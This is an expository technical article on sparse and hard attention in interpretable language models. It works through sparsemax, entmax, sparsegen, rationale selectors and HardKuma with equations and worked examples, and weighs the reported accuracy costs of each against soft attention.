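# Sparse and hard attention for interpretable language models, and what it costs in accuracy

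## Attention, self-explaining models and how an accuracy cost is measured

Attention is a neural network component that combines a list of vectors, usually one for each word of a text, into a single vector by taking a weighted average. The network computes new weights for every input. They show how much each vector contributed to the average, so they might seem to explain the network's output. Some researchers have built language models in which most attention weights are exactly zero, which leaves a reader only a few words to inspect. Such a model may lose accuracy, and the few remaining words may still not explain its output.

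Attention entered deep learning around 2014, through machine translation. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (Correia and Colombini, 2021) traces it to a limitation of earlier translation systems, which compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and quickly got worse as sentences got longer. RNNSearch instead kept a sequence of vectors for the source sentence and computed a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation. The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, repeats this kind of operation in every layer.

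### From scores to weights

Take a classifier that has to label the restaurant review "The soup was cold" as positive or negative. An encoder (the part of the network that turns words into vectors) produces one vector per word, and a small scoring function then gives each vector a number, its score. Suppose the four scores are 0, 2.4, 0 and 3. The softmax function turns them into weights:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

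Here $z_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $p_i$ its weight. The exponentials are 1, 11.0, 1 and 20.1, which add up to 33.1, and dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.03, 0.33, 0.03 and 0.61. The network then forms the average $r = \sum_i p_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$. If the vectors are (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −4), the average is (0.70, −2.37), and the last layer computes the label from those two numbers. (Real vectors have hundreds of entries.)

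The exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax gives every finite score a positive weight. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) points out that a weight could be zero only if its score were minus infinity. Every element of the input therefore makes at least a small contribution to the decision, as *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (2017) puts it.

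This hardly matters for four words, but film reviews in IMDB, a standard test collection, average about 280 words. If ten of those words get large weights and the other 270 get 0.001 each, a reader who sees only the top ten misses 27% of the weight. Explanations nonetheless usually show only the *k* words with the largest weights. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, class this as a filter applied to the model afterwards. Someone has to choose *k*, and the words left out still took part in the computation.

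### Soft, sparse and hard attention

Attention computed with softmax is called soft attention. In sparse attention some of the weights are exactly zero. Hard attention makes an all-or-nothing choice of positions, often of a single one. The same four scores give:

| | The | soup | was | cold | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (softmax) | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.61 | (0.70, −2.37) |
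| Sparse (sparsemax) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | (0.40, −3.20) |
| Hard (highest score only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, −4) |

The middle row uses sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that projects the scores onto the nearest probability distribution. Martins and Astudillo introduced it in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) and described it as a compromise between soft and hard operations that still allows training by ordinary gradient methods.

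One test of sparse attention used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the premise describes a boy who rides a camel through a crowd while talking on his phone, and the hypothesis is that a boy is riding an animal. The model gave non-zero attention weight to only three words in the premise, "rides", "on" and "camel".

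Words selected in this way form a rationale, the part of the input on which a model bases its prediction. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, ask that a rationale be short and sufficient, meaning that a correct prediction is possible from the rationale alone. When a model compares two texts, a list of words from each doesn't show which words the model matched. An alignment shows this with a set of links between the words or sentences of the two texts. Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, write the alignment as a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the strength of the link between piece *i* of the first text and piece *j* of the second. A reader can check such a matrix only if nearly all its entries are zero.

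The term "sparse attention" also describes a way to process long texts quickly, which has little to do with explanation. Engineers skip most pairs of positions, often choosing which to skip by position alone. For example, each word may attend only to its nearest few hundred neighbours. Softmax still gives every position inside that window a weight above zero, and positions outside it get zero to save computation. Sparsemax saves much less computation because it needs every score before it can determine which weights are zero. Martins and Astudillo thought it less suited to graphics processors than softmax because it has to sort or search the scores, although the backward pass of training can skip the zeros. Below, "sparse attention" means sparsity for explanation unless speed is stated as the purpose.

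### Self-explaining models and post hoc explanations

In a self-explaining model, the explanation is a component of the model's own computation, fixed by its architecture and training. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) requires this interpretable component to lie on the path from input to output, so that modifying it directly alters the output. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. One such procedure, erasure, removes a word and runs the model again to see whether the output changes. Another uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a word's vector.

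Ordinary softmax attention also lies on the path from input to output, so the survey's criterion is fairly easy to meet. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise" and that self-explaining models should face the same tests as post hoc methods. They used attention as their example because several 2019 papers had disputed whether it counts as an explanation.

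The tests should measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people or matches human annotation, and the two can differ widely. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system, even though the highlights have no connection with how it reached any answer. They also describe a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, which may be the worst case. They advise keeping human judgement and human-annotated answers out of any test of faithfulness.

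Most current tests intervene on the input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when one deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when one keeps only those words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the explanation must predict the size of the change in advance. One computes the expected change in the output from masking a word, $\Delta\hat{\ell}$, using only the relevance scores, then masks the word, runs the model and observes the actual change, $\Delta\ell$. The explanation passes if $|\Delta\ell - \Delta\hat{\ell}| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The definition also requires that training should have prepared the model for such interventions, presumably because an input unlike anything in training could shift the output simply because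 it is unfamiliar.

No single test can establish whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ.

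### Measuring an accuracy cost

Researchers disagree about whether building a model to explain itself is worth the trouble, and part of the disagreement is about performance. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes one camp that thinks only models designed for explanation can be explained, and another that thinks this constraint unnecessary and too restrictive for competitive results. The accuracy cost puts a number on the second camp's worry:

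$$\text{cost} = A_{\text{soft}} - A_{\text{constrained}}$$

Here $A$ is task accuracy in percentage points. The two models should differ only in the constraint. A negative cost means the constrained model was more accurate.

Martins and Astudillo's experiment comes close to the ideal. They trained on SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, and kept the same recurrent encoder (a network that processes words in order and carries a running state) while swapping the attention function. On the test set, soft attention scored 82.08%, sparsemax 82.20%, and a model with no attention 80.99%. The accuracy cost of sparsemax was therefore −0.12 points, a gain of about a dozen of the nearly 10,000 test pairs, but on the development set soft attention was ahead by 0.34 points. The results are best read as showing no accuracy cost distinguishable from chance.

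Chance differences can be large. A random seed sets the numbers a network starts training from. In the most extreme case in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (2017), the same network had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.5% with one seed and 74.3% with another. Large pretrained models still have this problem. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that scores across five fine-tuning seeds had a variance of 18.22 (a standard deviation of about 4.3 points) on RTE, an inference test, but only 0.07 on QQP, a test with question pairs.

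By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level requires $n \approx 21\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs of each model, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, measured $\sigma \approx 4.4$ points, and concluded that it would need about 11 seeds per model to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 400 by the same formula. About ten would be enough with $\sigma = 0.7$, the value Bastings and colleagues give for a sentiment classifier that uses the full text. Many of the accuracy costs at issue are around one point or less, so comparing a single run of each model usually can't establish them.

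Treviso and Martins searched over learning rates and regularisation strengths for their soft and sparse classifiers. For two comparison models that select words by random sampling, they set a handful of values and otherwise kept the published code's defaults. On IMDB, the sampling models also had 1.1 million trainable parameters, against 474,000 for the soft and sparse classifiers. The sampling models scored 86.99% and 91.06%, below the 91.79% of soft attention, but the gap can't be attributed to word selection alone because the models also differed in size and tuning.

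A drop in accuracy also means little without the share of the text that the model kept. Bastings and colleagues note that a basic word selector can keep the entire text. It is then an ordinary classifier, with no loss of accuracy and no explanation. In Treviso and Martins's IMDB experiment, sparsemax reached 91.52% accuracy and kept about 13 words per review. Entmax with alpha = 1.5, a mapping between softmax and sparsemax, reached nearly the same accuracy, 91.72%, but kept about 28 words, which made its explanations about twice as long.

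A loss of accuracy, if there is one, can have at least three causes. The most obvious is that the model's later layers receive less information. If the answer depends on many words, each slightly informative, a model that keeps only five of them will do worse, however well it is trained.

Difficulty in training can also lower the accuracy of models that select words. Gradient methods adjust a network in small steps, but no gradient passes through a discrete choice to keep or drop a word. Trying every subset is impractical, since even 20 words have more than a million subsets. One workaround, REINFORCE, samples a selection and raises or lowers its probability depending on how good the prediction was, which gives a noisy training signal. Bastings and colleagues devised HardKuma, a random variable that can equal exactly 0 or 1 but still lets gradients through, and compared it with a selector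 trained by REINFORCE on five-way sentiment classification. With around 40% of the text kept, HardKuma scored 45.84% and the REINFORCE model 42.22%, while the full-text classifier scored 47.4 ± 0.8%. Because both selectors kept about the same share of the text, the amount withheld can't explain the 3.6-point gap between them. Training probably explains much of it, though HardKuma can also pass a word on at partial strength, which the REINFORCE model cannot.

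Finally, the design may require a weaker network around the attention. Swanson and colleagues restrict their model's output to a linear function of the alignment, or a shallow network on top of it, so that one can attribute the prediction to particular links. This restriction could reduce accuracy even if the alignment left out nothing important, though they report accuracy comparable to strong attention baselines. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a general trade-off in interpretable designs, in which sparser weights or activations lower performance and matching a dense model would take a much larger sparse model. This concerns sparsity throughout the network, so it is only indirect evidence about attention weights.

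Because encoders differ so much in strength, the wrong baseline can completely hide a loss of accuracy. Treviso and Martins list SNLI accuracies of 78.34% for a recurrent classifier with soft attention and 85.49% for a model with HardKuma attention. The HardKuma model scores seven points higher despite its near-binary selection, but it also uses decomposable attention, which compares the words of the two sentences pair by pair and is a stronger architecture for this task, as Treviso and Martins say. Bastings and colleagues isolated the effect of the constraint by using decomposable attention in both models. Accuracy was 86.5% with softmax and 85.5% with HardKuma, which left 8.5% of the attention weights above zero.

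| Constrained model on SNLI | Accuracy | Soft-attention baseline | Accuracy | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardKuma, Treviso and Martins | 85.49 | Recurrent network (different architecture) | 78.34 | −7.15 |
| HardKuma, Bastings and colleagues | 85.5 | Decomposable attention (same architecture) | 86.5 | 1.0 |
| Sparsemax, Treviso and Martins | 78.78 | Recurrent network (same architecture) | 78.34 | −0.44 |
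| Sparsemax, Martins and Astudillo | 82.20 | Recurrent network (same architecture) | 82.08 | −0.12 |

The two recurrent baselines, both tested on SNLI with soft attention, differ by 3.7 points, which is more than the accuracy lost in any of the three like-for-like comparisons. But those comparisons use scores reported without any spread between seeds, so even HardKuma's one-point loss is best read as a rough estimate.

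## Sparsemax and entmax attention

Sparsemax replaces softmax in the step that turns attention scores into weights, and the rest of the network stays the same. Entmax and sparsegen, which came later, give more control over how many weights become zero.

### Projecting the scores onto the simplex

A list of weights is valid if none is negative and they sum to one. The set of all valid lists is the probability simplex. For three words it is a triangle in three-dimensional space with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A corner puts all the weight on one word, a point along an edge leaves one word out, and a point in the interior gives every word some weight. Softmax always lands in the interior. Sparsemax returns the point of the simplex $\Delta$ that lies closest to the scores:

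$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2$$

If three words have scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the scores sum to 1.9, so the point lies off the plane of the triangle. Subtracting 0.3 from each score gives the nearest point on the plane, (0.7, 0.5, −0.2), which is outside the triangle because its third number is negative. The nearest point of the triangle is (0.6, 0.4, 0), on the edge where the third word has zero weight.

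One can compute the result without any geometry. Martins and Astudillo show that the solution always has the form $p_i = \max(0, z_i - \tau)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on all the scores. Every word that keeps a positive weight loses the same amount, $\tau$. If one of them had lost more than another, moving a little weight towards it would bring the weights closer to the scores, so the point could not have been the nearest. The algorithm has four steps:

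1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge z_{(K)}$.
2. Find the support, the set of words that will keep a positive weight. Its size is the largest $k$ for which $1 + k z_{(k)} > \sum_{j \le k} z_{(j)}$.
3. Compute the threshold $\tau = \left(\sum_{j \le k} z_{(j)} - 1\right)/k$.
4. Subtract $\tau$ from every score and replace negative results with zero.

In the example, the inequality in step 2 holds for one word (2.0 > 1.0) and for two (2.6 > 1.8) but fails for three (1.3 < 1.9). The support therefore has two words, the threshold is (1.8 − 1)/2 = 0.4, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax gives the three words weights of 0.449, 0.368 and 0.183.

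Step 2 also shows how easily zeros arise. All $K$ words keep some weight only if the average score exceeds the lowest score by less than $1/K$. With three words the limit is 0.33, and the difference in the example is 0.53, so at least one word gets zero. For a 280-word film review the limit is below 0.004, so at least one zero is practically certain. A word always gets zero if its score is 1 or more below the highest, because otherwise the top word's weight would exceed 1.

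With both sparsemax and softmax, a higher score never gets a lower weight, equal scores get equal weights, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. But they behave differently when the text gets longer. If a fourth word with a score of 0.1 joins the example, the first word's softmax weight drops from 0.449 to 0.380, while its sparsemax weight stays at 0.6. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that a new word always takes weight from the others under softmax, but takes none under sparsemax and related functions if its score is low enough.

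### Why backpropagation still works

Backpropagation trains a network by calculating how a small change in each intermediate number would affect the final error. For an attention function, this requires the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how each weight changes with each score. A function that picks only the highest score has no useful Jacobian, because small changes in the scores usually don't affect its output, and at a tie the weight jumps from 0 to 1. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* rules out such a function as an attention mechanism for this reason.

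Sparsemax has no jumps. With only two words, the weight of the first depends on its lead $t$ over the second. It is 0 up to $t = -1$, then rises in a straight line, $(t+1)/2$, and stays at 1 from $t = 1$ onwards. For any number of words the Jacobian is

$$J = \text{Diag}(s) - \frac{s s^\top}{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the size of the support and $s$ is a list with a 1 for each word in the support and a 0 for each word outside it. In the three-word example this gives

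$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the first score rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the first weight goes up by 0.05 and the second goes down by 0.05. The formula fails only where a word is just entering or leaving the support, because the function has a kink there. Martins and Astudillo point out that one may use the slope from either side of the kink or any value in between. Scores very rarely land exactly on a kink, and the rectified linear units in most neural networks have the same kind of kink.

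The drawback of the row and column of zeros is that a word with zero weight sends no training signal through its score on that example, even if the model should have used that word. Under softmax, the third word's weight would still respond to its own score, at a rate of about 0.15. All words and examples share the same scoring function, so training on other examples can still lift a wrongly excluded word back above the threshold, but this is not guaranteed.

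### Entmax

Sparsemax and softmax look unrelated, but both solve a problem of the same form:

$$\arg\max_{p \in \Delta} \; p^\top z + H(p)$$

The term $p^\top z$ is the average score under the weights, and it is largest when the highest-scoring word has all the weight. $H$ is an entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. The Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, gives softmax, and the Gini entropy, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, gives sparsemax.

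Only sparsemax produces zeros, because the two entropies have different slopes at zero weight. The Shannon entropy has an infinite slope there, so giving a word a small enough weight always increases the total, however low the word's score. The Gini entropy has a slope of only ½, so a low enough score outweighs it and the word's weight stays at zero.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, filled the gap between the two with a family called entmax. It uses the Tsallis entropies, which have a parameter $\alpha$:

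$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^\alpha\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes the Shannon entropy, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is the Gini entropy. Entmax therefore runs from softmax to sparsemax, and every value of $\alpha$ above 1 permits zeros. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) adds the far end of the family, where an infinite $\alpha$ selects the highest score alone. The weights again come from a threshold, followed by a power:

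$$p_i = \max\left(0,\ (\alpha-1) z_i - \tau\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, entmax computes each weight by halving the score, subtracting the threshold and squaring the result. For the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is about −0.227, and the weights are 0.727², 0.627² and 0.277², or 0.529, 0.394 and 0.077. The third word keeps a small weight, although sparsemax removes it. Under 1.5-entmax, a word is sure to get zero only when its score is at least 2 below the highest. In general, the required gap is $1/(\alpha-1)$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

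Finding the threshold means solving a linear equation for sparsemax and a quadratic one for 1.5-entmax, so both have exact algorithms based on sorting. For other values of $\alpha$, Peters and colleagues used bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the threshold. The extra computing time was modest. A German-to-English translation system training on one 2016-era graphics card processed about 14,500 words per second with softmax, 13,000 with exact 1.5-entmax and 10,500 with bisection. These models also used the same function to choose output words from a large vocabulary, which takes much more computation than attention over one sentence.

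Values of $\alpha$ below 2 may also make training easier. The sparsemax Jacobian depends only on which words are in the support, so it is the same for weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). For other values of $\alpha$, each 1 in the list $s$ becomes $p_i^{2-\alpha}$, so the Jacobian also depends on the sizes of the weights. Peters and colleagues suggest that these gradients may be more informative.

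### Setting the degree of sparsity

When the sparsemax paper was under review for the machine learning conference ICML, one reviewer asked whether its sparsity could be controlled. Changing $\alpha$ is one way. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed another, called sparsegen, which adds a reward for concentrated weights to the projection. In its simplest form, sparsegen-lin, it is

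$$\arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2 - \lambda \|p\|^2 = \text{sparsemax}\left(\frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda < 1$$

The right-hand side shows that the reward only rescales the scores before an ordinary projection. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is sparsemax. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, all the weight moves to the highest score, and as $\lambda$ becomes very negative, the weights become equal. (One passage of the paper reverses these limits, contradicting its own formula.) *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* included the same scaling a year earlier but kept the scale at 1 in its experiments.

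Scaling the scores changes the outputs of all three functions, as the example shows. The last column is also the output of sparsegen-lin for the $\lambda$ in the second column.

| Scores multiplied by | $\lambda$ | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.393, 0.356, 0.251 | 0.437, 0.373, 0.190 | 0.517, 0.417, 0.067 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.449, 0.368, 0.183 | 0.529, 0.394, 0.077 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
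| 2 | 0.5 | 0.545, 0.365, 0.090 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.725, 0.267, 0.008 | 0.831, 0.169, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The number of zeros therefore depends on the size of the scores as much as on the choice of function. This weakens the control that $\lambda$ provides, because the network learns its own scoring function and could in principle cancel any fixed $\lambda$ by learning smaller scores. However, Laha and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ still gave sparser attention on average in both translation and summarisation.

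Laha and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. From French to English, softmax scored 36.38, sparsemax 36.73 and sparsegen-lin 37.27. From English to French, softmax scored 36.00 and both sparse functions 35.78. They chose sparsegen-lin's $\lambda$ on validation data, so the fairest comparison is with a softmax whose scale they also tuned, which scored 36.63 and 36.08. Sparsegen-lin beat that softmax by 0.64 points from French to English and trailed it by 0.30 from English to French. They don't report how much scores vary between seeds, so neither difference means much.

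Neither $\alpha$ nor $\lambda$ directly fixes the number of zeros. *r-softmax* (Bałazy, Struski and colleagues, 2023) modifies softmax to take the sparsity rate as a setting. Vasylenko and colleagues note that the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as a text gets longer, so entmax with a fixed scale can concentrate attention on too few words and drop relevant ones. Their variant for transformers multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta (\log n)^\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of words and the model learns how the factor should change with length. Researchers had used entmax in transformers since at least *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019).

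### The SNLI experiment

In their SNLI experiment, Martins and Astudillo represented each word by a fixed, pretrained vector of 300 numbers, projected it to a smaller size and passed it to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network. One GRU read the premise and produced a state $h_t$ after each word. A second GRU read the hypothesis, starting from the last premise state, and finished in a state $h_N$. The attention part then gave each premise word a score that also depended on the hypothesis:

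$$z_t = v^\top \tanh(W^{pm} h_t + W^{hm} h_N + b^m)$$

The attention function turned these scores into weights, and the network used them to compute $r$, the weighted average of the premise states. Another layer combined $r$ with $h_N$, and the final layer predicted entailment, contradiction or neutral.

They trained four versions. One had no attention and used the last premise state in place of $r$. The logistic version passed each score separately through a function that returns a number between 0 and 1, so its weights didn't have to sum to one. The other two used softmax and sparsemax.

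| Weights on the premise | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| Logistic | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Attention raised the test score by about a point, but only when the word weights had to sum to a fixed total. Logistic weights, which have no such constraint, scored slightly lower than no attention.

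Softmax and sparsemax rank differently in the two columns, so a repeat of the experiment is useful. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* repeats it with the same implementation and the same search over settings. This time softmax scored 81.66% on the test set and sparsemax 82.39%. The softmax score changed by 0.42 points between the two papers, more than three times the original 0.12-point gap between softmax and sparsemax. Sparsemax was ahead on the test set both times, but two runs are too few to establish a gain.

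Martins and Astudillo acknowledge that Rocktäschel and colleagues, whose architecture they copied, had reported higher accuracy in 2015, with 82.3% for soft attention and 83.5% for a more elaborate model that computes attention anew for each word of the hypothesis. They suggest that different word vectors and a different recurrent unit may explain the gap between their own soft-attention result and the 82.3%. One of the ICML reviewers raised the same comparison and found the accuracy argument for sparsemax unclear. The higher scores don't affect the comparison between softmax and sparsemax within one architecture, but it remains unclear whether the result would carry over to a stronger one.

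The same reviewer asked how sparse the attention was in general, and what softmax would have highlighted in the same sentences. The preprint contains four examples and no average. In the camel example, 3 of the 15 premise words had non-zero weights. The other three premises kept 4 of 14, 3 of 9 and 5 of 26. That comes to just under a quarter of the words, but Martins and Astudillo took the sentences from Rocktäschel and colleagues' paper and the model classified all four correctly, so they may not be typical. (Treviso and Martins later counted the selected words in their comparison on five datasets.)

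The network's design also limits what the zeros mean. The hypothesis GRU starts from the last premise state, and its final state feeds the last layers directly, so information about any premise word can reach the answer without going through the attention weights. Each premise state also carries information about the words before it, so the state at "rides" may partly encode "boy". A weight of zero on "boy" therefore means only that the state at that position is absent from the average, and the model may still have used the word.

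### How many words stay active in translation

Peters and colleagues counted how many source tokens (words or pieces of words) received attention for each output token in German-to-English translation. Softmax attended to the whole sentence, an average of 24.25 tokens, while 1.5-entmax averaged 5.55 and sparsemax 3.75.

Peters and colleagues claim that sparsity did not reduce their models' accuracy. Their translation results support this for 1.5-entmax, which scored highest in all six language directions. From English to German, it scored 22.42 BLEU, against 21.86 for softmax and 20.82 for sparsemax. But each model used the same function to compute attention and to choose the next output token, so the scores don't isolate the effect of attention. When the researchers varied only the attention function in German-to-English translation, sparser attention very slightly improved validation accuracy.

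Their other task was to produce inflected word forms, such as "drawn" from "draw", in 86 languages. Here they report every combination of attention and output function, each averaged over three runs:

| Output function | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.15 | 92.32 | 90.98 |
| 1.5-entmax | 94.36 | 94.44 | 94.05 |
| Sparsemax | 94.59 | 94.47 | 94.32 |

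In a network with an ordinary softmax output, sparsemax attention scored 2.17 points lower than softmax attention. With either of the sparse outputs, it scored about 0.3 points lower. When the training data was cut to about a tenth per language, sparsemax attention with a softmax output scored 0.58 points higher. The claim that sparse attention doesn't reduce accuracy therefore holds for most of these settings, but clearly fails for a softmax output with the full training data. The effect of sparse attention on accuracy seems to depend on the rest of the network.

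### Sparse weights are still graded

Sparsemax and entmax exclude some words completely and divide the weight unequally among the rest. Because this is not an all-or-nothing choice, they avoid the training difficulties of hard attention. In the worked example, the network receives a mixture of 60% of one word's vector and 40% of another's, which corresponds to neither word.

The number of words with nonzero weight also varies with the input. If one word's score is at least 1 above all the others, sparsemax gives that word all the weight, which is the same as a hard choice. If all the scores are equal, every word gets the same nonzero weight.

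A reader of such an explanation therefore has to look at the sizes of the weights. If two words have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, both count as selected, but the second adds almost nothing to the average unless its vector is very large.

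## Classifiers that read only selected words

With sparsemax attention, a word of zero weight can still affect the answer, because the recurrent network reads the whole sentence before it computes the weights. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, avoided this by selecting the words first and making the prediction afterwards. One network, the selector, reads the full text and decides which words to keep. A second network, the classifier, receives only those words, which form the rationale. (Lei and colleagues call the two networks the generator and the encoder.)

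The classifier cannot use a word that the selector drops, which is a stronger guarantee than a zero attention weight gives. But the selector reads the whole text, and its choice of words can itself carry information about the answer.

### The selector and its objective

The main experiment used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where people describe a beer in about 145 words and rate its look, smell, palate and other aspects from 0 to 5 stars. Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a 0-to-1 range and trained the model to predict them, so the classifier here outputs a number.

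The selector is a recurrent network that reads the review in both directions and computes the probability of keeping each word. It then draws a 0 or a 1 for each word. These draws form a binary mask $z$, and the classifier receives each word's vector multiplied by its entry in the mask. In the simpler version, the draws are independent once the selector has read the text. In the recurrent version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

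The training data contain only reviews and ratings, so nothing tells the selector which words are the right ones. It learns them indirectly, by minimising an expected cost together with the classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|x)}\left[(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i z_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}|\right]$$

Here $y$ is the true rating and $\hat{y}$ is the rating predicted from the kept words. The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ for every word kept. The third adds a penalty of $\lambda_2$ for every place where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back, which favours phrases over scattered words.

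Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice that. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, adding a word to the end of a phrase raises the penalty by 0.0003. An isolated word adds 0.0015, because it also creates two breaks. The selector should therefore keep an isolated word only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0015. For comparison, a classifier that reads the full text has a mean squared error of 0.0087.

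### Why the gradient is noisy

Backpropagation can't pass through the draws of 0 or 1, and a 145-word review has about $4 \times 10^{43}$ possible masks, far too many to try. This affects only the selector, because the classifier is an ordinary differentiable network once the mask is fixed.

For the selector, Lei and colleagues used a method in the style of REINFORCE, which rests on an identity. If $c(z)$ is the cost of mask $z$ and $\phi$ stands for the selector's parameters, then

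$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[c(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[c(z)\, \nabla_\phi \log p(z|x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it. These estimates are correct on average, but individual ones can be far off. Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.10 with the word and 0.12 without it. Raising the probability changes the expected loss at a rate of −0.02. But a single sampled mask gives an estimate of +0.20 if it keeps the word and −0.24 if it drops it. Both estimates are at least ten times too large in magnitude, and the first, which occurs half the time, has the wrong sign.

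The problem gets worse with 145 words, because every draw in a sample receives the same total cost and we can't tell from one sample which word lowered it. Subtracting a typical cost from $c(z)$ reduces the noise. In the one-word example, subtracting 0.11 would remove it completely. Lei and colleagues mention this kind of variance reduction as a possible improvement.

### HardKuma

Bastings and colleagues replaced the draw of 0 or 1 with a draw from HardKuma, which can also give any value in between. Its name comes from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. The selector computes an $a$ and a $b$ for each word. Three steps then produce the word's mask value $h$:

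1. Sample. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}$, which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
2. Stretch. Compute $t = l + (r - l)k$, where $l$ is slightly below 0 and $r$ slightly above 1.
3. Clip. Replace a negative $t$ with 0 and a $t$ above 1 with 1.

With $a = b = 0.5$ and a stretched interval from −0.1 to 1.1, three draws might go as follows:

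| $u$ | $k$ | $t$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The probability of an exact 0 is the probability that $t$ falls at or below 0, which happens when $k$ is at most 0.1/1.2. The Kumaraswamy distribution has a simple formula for the probability of a value up to $k$, $F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b$. In the example this gives

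$$P(h = 0) = F(0.1/1.2) \approx 0.157, \qquad P(h = 1) = 1 - F(1.1/1.2) \approx 0.206$$

The remaining 0.637 is the probability of a value strictly between 0 and 1.

All the randomness is in $u$, which doesn't depend on the network. Once $u$ is fixed, $h$ is an ordinary function of $a$ and $b$, so backpropagation can calculate its slope. With $u = 0.5$, for example, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises $h$ from 0.575 to 0.643. The slope is zero when clipping has set $h$ to 0 or 1, so in the example about 36% of draws give no gradient from the prediction error for that word's $a$ and $b$. The other draws still provide one, and the gradient doesn't swing as widely between draws as it does with REINFORCE.

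The length penalty doesn't need sampling at all. The expected number of kept words is the sum of each word's probability of a non-zero value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{words kept}] = \sum_i \left(1 - P(h_i = 0)\right)$$

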